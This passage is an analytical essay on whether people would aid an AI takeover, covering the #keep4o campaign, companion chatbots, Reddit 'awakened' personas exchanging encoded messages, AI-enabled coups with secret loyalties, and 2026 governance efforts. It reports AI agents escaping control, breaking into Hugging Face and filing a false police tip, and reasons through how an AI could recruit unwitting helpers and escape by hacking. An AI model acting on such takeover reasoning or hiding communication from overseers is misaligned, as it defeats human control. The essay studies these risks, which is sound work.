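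Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, for example as a friend or companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai warns that people may exaggerate their grief for an audience.

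*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and found 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a relationship, 31 percent the style or quality of its answers, and 29 percent users' rights. One post could give two reasons. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-4o, so the percentages may not be exact.

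On this evidence, the campaign was partly about love and partly about ordinary consumer complaints. It opposed OpenAI, not humanity, and many of its members also disliked GPT-5. If they sided with an AI, they sided with one model against its successor.

The campaign still matters for safety because switching a model off is one of the main ways people can control it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that attachment can make later safety updates politically difficult or commercially costly. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a researcher's similar warning that a model trained to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. OpenAI had already withdrawn one update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people too much. Wu recounts that an OpenAI employee who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. Campaigners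 saw remarks like this as cruelty towards vulnerable users.

In a press release of 10 February 2026, the campaigners asked OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, apologise and publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Publishing the weights would have ended OpenAI's control over whether people could use the model. The Chinese version, *#keep4o 社群新聞稿 敬請轉發* (2026), sets out all three demands and credits the translation to Claude, an AI from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that in October the campaigner BlueBeba proposed a compromise in which OpenAI would release the weights but keep its training data and methods secret. BlueBeba compared this to handing over a finished dish without the recipe.

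Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model and nobody can recall it. This matters little for GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models. But publishing the weights of a model that was trying to take over would give it almost everything it needed, and people might demand their publication simply out of affection for the model.

### Companions and allegiance

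Many more people have some kind of relationship with a chatbot than joined #keep4o. In November 2026 Gallup published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice.

Most of the young people who used AI companions also had a strong in-person friendship. About 93 percent of the whole sample had at least one, so even if everyone without one had used an AI companion, nearly four fifths of the companion users would still have had one. In most countries, companion users were more likely to rate the quality of the companionship as medium than as high or low. Almost half of the Australian users rated it as high, but only 12 percent of the Polish users did.

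People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup couldn't tell whether loneliness had led them to AI or AI had affected their social lives. The cause matters because if AI companions make people lonelier, users could grow more attached to them while losing the friends who might have talked them out of a bad idea.

Attachment becomes allegiance only when someone is willing to help the AI against other people. A person can love a dog and still put a child's safety first. Someone attached to a companion AI is attached to a particular character, and that attachment needn't extend to the system that runs a power station. But many small favours don't require allegiance, and somebody who would never betray their country for a chatbot might keep its secret or save a copy of it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY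 versions* that some users were already building their own versions of GPT-4o before its February shutdown.

### Users who post for their chatbots

Some people went beyond defending a chatbot and began to speak for it. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She found that from early April 2025, many users reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a particular persona. The vast majority of cases involved GPT-4o.

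In a typical case, the user introduced the persona on Reddit and gradually stopped posting about anything else. By July the persona was writing almost everything the account posted. The personas wrote at length about spirals, consciousness and unity among AIs. Their users set up forums and websites, spread texts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and published manifestos, often hoping that developers would train future models on them. Some campaigned for AI rights, which Lopez considers the most legitimate of these projects.

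In one exchange between two personas, the messages changed to an encoding that computers can read easily but people can't. Lopez thinks the users copying the messages back and forth could probably no longer follow them. The decoded messages included a commitment to non-violence. Some personas also wrote plans for replacing our civilisation, which Lopez found very silly, and they generally supported each other's plans.

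Lopez takes seriously the possibility that the personas were trying to prepare a takeover, but thinks it more likely that the pattern spread because it led people to spread it, without anyone planning this. She was looking for such cases and doesn't estimate how many people were involved, so her report can't show how common they were. Personas that opposed the spiral ideas seemed to be copying their users' opinions, which suggests that users also influenced the personas. The activity declined after OpenAI removed GPT-4o that August. Some users had given up earlier, most often because a persona told them too blatant a lie.

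One reader objected to the comparison with parasites. The reader argued that if users believed the personas were conscious beings in trouble, posting strange texts on their behalf would be misguided altruism. The reader compared Lopez's account to a description of Christians that treats the Bible as an infectious text and never mentions what Christians believe. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity played a part, but thought the personas also kept people involved by making them feel important.

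In a conflict, an altruist who learned that an AI was hurting people would have a reason to stop helping it, while someone who enjoyed being one of the chosen few might prefer not to believe evidence of the harm.

In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported on one of the more formal groups, the United Foundation of AI Rights, which is small and says it is led by three people and seven AIs. One of its aims is to protect AI systems from deletion, but it doesn't claim that all of them are conscious.

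### People who expect to use the AI

The most powerful people helping AI systems might think they are helping themselves. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

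Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, for example, hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union, but an elite unit wouldn't storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do this work and obeyed whoever was in charge, coup plotters wouldn't need to persuade anyone.

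Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, describes three routes to an AI-enabled coup. Plotters could turn an existing army against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. Someone could also give a system a secret loyalty during its development, which would be hard to detect. A government might then hand its defences to a system that was really working for one of the engineers.

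A coup of this kind wouldn't be an AI takeover as long as the people stayed in control, but they might not. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the coup, and couldn't easily use other people to control it, because those people might expose them. After the coup they would have many enemies at home and no other army. Even if they came to suspect the AI, they could lose their power and perhaps their lives if they switched it off.

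Papen's position in 1933 was similar. Hitler's first cabinet contained only two other Nazis, and Papen, as vice-chancellor, thought this would be enough to contain Hitler. Within eighteen months, Hitler's men had murdered two of Papen's aides and put Papen under house arrest, and he had no force of his own to use against them.

The same commenter pointed out some evidence in the other direction. If an AI took over a country and then handed power back to the person who had asked it to, its developers would seem to have succeeded in making it obedient. Plotters could also test the system on smaller tasks first. But a system with plans of its own would have a strong reason to pass those tests, and a president in a hurry might not run many.

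A coup would also make it harder for everyone else to resist AI later. In the earlier example with three factions, one defection could make the others give up. A government that depended on an AI to stay in power might defect without deciding to.

### How much help would an AI need?

An AI takeover would need both people's labour and their loyalty. AI systems currently depend heavily on human labour, but the people who provide it would do the same work for any paying customer. The table lists labour and loyalty separately for some of the things an AI would need.

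| Need | Who provides it now | Would they have to know they were helping an AI take over? | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and repairs | Technicians in power stations and data centres | No | Repair robots |
| New chips | Specialised workers in several countries | No | Automated factories, probably much later |
| Errands | Employees, contractors and people on sites like RentAHuman | No | Delivery robots and online services |
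| A way out of the developer's control | Possibly an insider | Not if they were deceived | Hacking |
| Force | Soldiers and police | Often, once they met resistance | Drones and other robots |
| Political protection | Officials and voters | They would know they were protecting an AI, but might misjudge its aims | Nothing obvious, until the AI could defend itself |

Robots would gradually reduce an AI's need for human labour, starting with routine jobs. Its need for loyal people could disappear sooner. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no person had to let them in. An AI that could escape by hacking, earn money and pay for ordinary services might not need anyone to help it knowingly until people started trying to shut it down.

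At that point the AI system would need somebody to defend it, or at least to delay the others. A frightened government, an ambitious general or a crowd of sympathetic users could matter most then. Its human supporters would have the most bargaining power early on, before robots could replace them, but they would also be least likely to realise it then.

### Employees who don't know whom they serve

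Most people who helped an AI take over might just be doing their jobs. About forty years ago, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen warned that a company could lose all its people without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. JURIST raises this idea when discussing RentAHuman, where the people are still there but an AI gives the instructions. An electrician who receives a work order from head office rarely checks whether a person wrote it, and would have even less reason to check if AI managers became normal.

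The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women adjusted dials all day without knowing that the machines were separating uranium. But they knew they were working for the American government in a war, and most would probably have approved of the aim. An AI's employees would also be wrong about who employed them.

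An AI would also have good reason to prefer helpers who don't know the truth, because under any reasonable assumption the risk of exposure rises with the number of people who know. Suppose, for illustration, that each knowing accomplice has a 5 percent chance of informing the authorities. The chance that at least one informs is about 10 percent with two accomplices, 40 percent with ten, and 92 percent with fifty. Fifty electricians and drivers with ordinary work orders wouldn't know there was anything to report.

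Ignorant helpers have drawbacks, though. They might mention something odd to a colleague, and they would have no reason to cover for the AI. They also can't do work whose purpose is obvious. A technician might install a thousand extra chips without questioning it, but guards whom the AI ordered to keep government inspectors out would want to know why.

Above all, most people who unknowingly work for an AI could stop once they found out, though it is less certain that they would. The countries that Germany occupied in the Second World War ran largely on police, clerks and railway workers who kept doing their old jobs, knowing who was in charge. Many needed the wages or feared punishment, and each could think that someone else would do the work anyway. An electrician who learned that an AI now ran head office might reason the same way, particularly if the power was still on and the pay still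 arrived.

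## The present record: rivalry and cooperation over AI

An electrician can stop working for an AI only after somebody discovers it is running head office, and by then several companies and governments might have to act together to stop it. Nobody has tested them on anything so serious, but in 2026 they competed fiercely over AI while also dealing with systems that ignored instructions, so we can judge how well they coordinate now.

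### Chip controls

The United States tries to slow down Chinese AI by restricting exports of advanced chips. Sellers need a licence from the Commerce Department, and *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that this includes sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. Licence conditions in the Federal Register (2026) still allow an exporter to ship a chip to China if the total is no more than half of what it ships to American customers and the buyer screens the people who use the chips remotely.

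Chinese laboratories can use chips without owning them by renting time on them in foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this remote access entirely. Some chips reach China anyway. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia told the Senate on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips.

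The controls are meant for competition between states, but they could also help people against an AI system. In Karnofsky's story, copies of an AI earn money and rent more computers. A data centre required to identify its remote customers would be more likely to notice this. Governments that knew where the advanced chips were could also check whether a rival was keeping to an agreed limit. But the controls also give Chinese companies a reason to hide their chips and develop a supply that American officials cannot monitor.

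The two governments have managed to bargain over restrictions like these. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* (2025), the United States suspended an export rule for a year in November 2025, and China suspended controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Either could bring back its restrictions if the other cheated, so neither had to trust the other much. The same threat would be less effective at protecting an agreement to halt a dangerous AI project, because a country that secretly finished the project might no longer care about trade restrictions.

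### Talks between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip controls out of the discussion. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first dialogue on AI within the countries' trade talks.

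Within a week, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). But the Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), still calls it AI.

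A more serious problem is that the White House didn't say what counts as an incident. In November Bessent said the channel would let either country promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to the Russian outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, the next talks were still due and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

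Even a simple warning channel could prevent a disaster. If an American AI system escaped and attacked Chinese power stations, Beijing might reasonably think that Washington had ordered the attack, and Washington would need a quick way to deny it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had shown them how slowly their messages travelled. But Beijing might not believe a denial sent by hotline, because a government that had ordered the attack would also blame a runaway AI. The two countries would therefore also need some way to check each other's account.

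The summit achieved no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Stan notes that the United States has asked the G20 countries not to govern AI.

Earlier agreements were also modest. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared at Bletchley Park in England that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. A year later Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it mainly concerns human rights and excludes national defence. None of these agreements limits how powerful an AI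 system a company may build.

In September 2026 the UN Security Council heard from Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. Bengio complained in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that companies admit their products could be catastrophic but say they are locked in a race. He later compared the meeting with one in 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. That plan failed within a year because neither superpower would stop first. Governments didn't agree on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons until 1968.

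Even close allies have had trouble working together. The American government asked the country's AI companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangers. It dropped the request in October, according to *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026).

### Companies that ask for rules and keep racing

In October Google announced its Gemini 4 Carbon model only two weeks after its previous one (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #192*). By 19 November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had two new models and Google had two more (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #195*). The 2026 investment plans that Fortune reported in October for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta total as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

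Yet some of the same companies want limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to coordinate to slow AI's advance. Anthropic and OpenAI both told British lawmakers in October that voluntary pledges were not enough, according to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold*. The companies may be sincere even if they won't slow down alone, just as a landowner in Hume's example could want everyone to dig and still refuse to dig alone.

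Many people doubt the AI companies' warnings, and some commentators think the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem impressive, to distract people from present harms, or to get rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more. These are good reasons to think the worry is real, but a company that is right about the danger could still draft a law to suit itself.

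The companies' main joint commitment is an accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI among the signatories. Each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to assess them and form a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

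Audits can help even without penalties, because a company may behave better if it expects someone to look. But the benefit depends on what the auditor can tell others. Linford cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought control over what their evaluators publish. No Chinese company took part, so even perfect compliance wouldn't have removed the argument that China will build the technology if America doesn't.

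Companies do sometimes hold back on their own. OpenAI scrapped Astra 6.1 in September. The journalist Jasper Jackson thought the decision looked right but shouldn't have been OpenAI's to make. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. In November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their most capable internal models could be released safely. According to *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026), they were debating whether to keep such models for internal use or stop training new ones. Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from people who would misuse it, but offers less protection from the model itself. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does its damage while working inside the company that built it.

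### Should safety researchers leave?

On 8 October Bengio addressed researchers at the leading companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He argues that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the arguments that America must get there before China, or one American company before another, because he thinks none of them is ready to build AI safely.

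In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and important staff members who stayed publicly endorsed his warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. They resemble Park and Tegmark's defeatists, though many of them would say they are resisting from the inside.

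Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, including access to far more information and resources than the public has. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but considers current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Someone with those views could reasonably want to still be at the company when the models become more dangerous. A year before Bengio's appeal, Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

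The case for each position depends partly on how many others leave. If one researcher resigns, the company hires a replacement who may be less worried, but if several hundred resigned together, it might have to delay its next model. Each researcher could therefore be right to stay given what the others are doing, even if they would all prefer to leave together. These researchers know each other, understand the danger and mostly agree about it, so it is discouraging that they haven't solved this coordination problem.

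Researchers can also leave the company and keep working on its models. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, which sent two of the people who investigated OpenAI's agents. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. Outside evaluators don't face this pressure, but they can investigate only as far as the companies or the law allows.

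### Laws, delays and a lawsuit

A government can make all the companies in its territory slow down together, so that none loses ground to the others. In the United States, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate AI by 4 December 2026, but none had become law. According to Transformer's comparison, *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate AI models and block dangerous ones, and all three would leave stronger state laws in place.

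| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable when their models unintentionally harm outsiders, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

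The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a united humanity might want, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and Google could release many more models in that time. The companies have also been trying to influence what becomes law. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that Anthropic's draft was better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

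The European Union has delayed part of its AI Act. The Act would have imposed duties on many high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed those duties to December 2027 and others to August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude pictures of people, with effect from 2 December. Legislators can evidently act within months when a harm is easy to picture and few powerful companies depend on what causes it, but neither is true of an AI takeover.

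The most bitter dispute in America has been between the company Anthropic and the military. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

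The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. An army has good reason not to depend on a weapon that a contractor can change during a war. A company with hidden influence over military AI could also plan the kind of coup that Davidson and his colleagues fear. But a developer that can refuse some uses is also an obstacle to a president who wants to use AI against his own people. And if an AI system began acting on its own, its developer might be the only one who knew how to stop it.

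### A false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed this and other cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

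The tip was marked as spam, so it did little harm. This ordinary defence didn't depend on anyone knowing that an AI had written the message. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives to an innocent person's door, and for two months nobody would have warned them to be suspicious. By comparison, OpenAI's agents had begun organising themselves within hours.

People acted faster once they knew about the problem. Anthropic had suspended live internet access for all its internal tests by the time it published its report. But the police had to rely on the company to notice the problem and to admit it. Four days after the disclosure, Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that an open letter also called for companies to make AI breaches public. Such a rule would shorten the time between a company noticing a breach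 and disclosing it, but not the time it takes to notice.

### How well people coordinate now

The table scores people on the five parts of coordination capacity. The judgments are rough, and a new treaty or law could change them.

| | Between states | Between companies | Within states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating | Improving. The US and China have agreed on a warning channel but not publicly defined an incident. | Mixed. Leaders and staff speak openly about risk, but companies keep their strongest models private. | Good, through the press, courts and legislatures, but only after a company discloses a problem. |
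| Agreeing on an aim | Weak. Both powers want warnings, and both want to lead. | Weak. Some want a slower pace, but not if they would fall behind. | Mixed. Most Americans want AI to slow down, and their president doesn't. |
| Making promises binding | Weak on safety. Better on trade, where each can retaliate. | Weak. The September accord is voluntary. | Strong once there is a law, but the most important laws are drafts. |
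| Punishing defectors | The US can withhold chips, but does so to stay ahead of China, not to enforce a safety agreement. | Weak. Companies can only criticise each other or appeal to governments. | Strong. Governments can fine, sue or blacklist a company, though not always for the right reason. |
| Acting in time | Six days to agree on a channel, but at least seven more weeks without public details of how it would work. | Fast when one company acts alone, slow when several must agree. | Slow. New duties take from months to years. |

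Within one country, people are good at making promises binding and punishing those who break them, the two things OpenAI's agents did worst. But courts and police lose most of their power at the border, and an agreement to stop building dangerous AI would have to be international. Cooperation between the United States and China is currently slow, and neither country can bind the other to its promises.

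### Does rivalry endanger people or protect them?

Much of this record supports the view that rivalry makes a takeover more likely. Companies release models within days of each other. They say that competitors prevent them from slowing down, and they ask governments for rules, but the American government cites China as a reason to go faster. A single person running every AI project could at least decide to wait.

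But that person could also decide not to wait, and nobody could object. The record includes many cases of one centre of power checking another. A court ruled against the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, although another court disagreed. British officials test American models, METR investigated OpenAI, and American states can pass laws that Congress won't. An AI that deceived one of these bodies would still have to deal with the others. This resembles Buterin's case for local defences and the way the scattered Maya dynasties avoided complete conquest.

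Which effect is stronger depends largely on what happens after one company fails. Suppose ten companies each have a 5 percent chance of losing control of a dangerous system, and their failures are independent. The chance that at least one fails is about 40 percent, but the chance that all ten fail is practically zero. If a single escaped system could defeat everybody, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect of a superintelligence, ten companies are much more dangerous than one. If the system would still have to overcome the other nine companies and their AI systems, ten could be safer than one.

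The second case requires the ten to be independent. If there were a 3 percent chance that a single flaw would make them all fail, the chance that they all failed would be at least 3 percent, however many companies there were. Some dependencies are already obvious, because many companies use Nvidia's chips and train their models in similar ways. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both do much of their work on the messaging service Slack, and that security testers got into Anthropic's Slack through weaknesses in other companies' products. An AI system that found such a weakness might be able to read both companies' plans for dealing with the system.

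Plurality also protects people only if some of the centres aren't in the race. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit with no shareholders to satisfy, to build AI that won't scheme against people. He writes that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to this work. That is roughly $1 for every $3,700 that the four American technology companies may invest this year.
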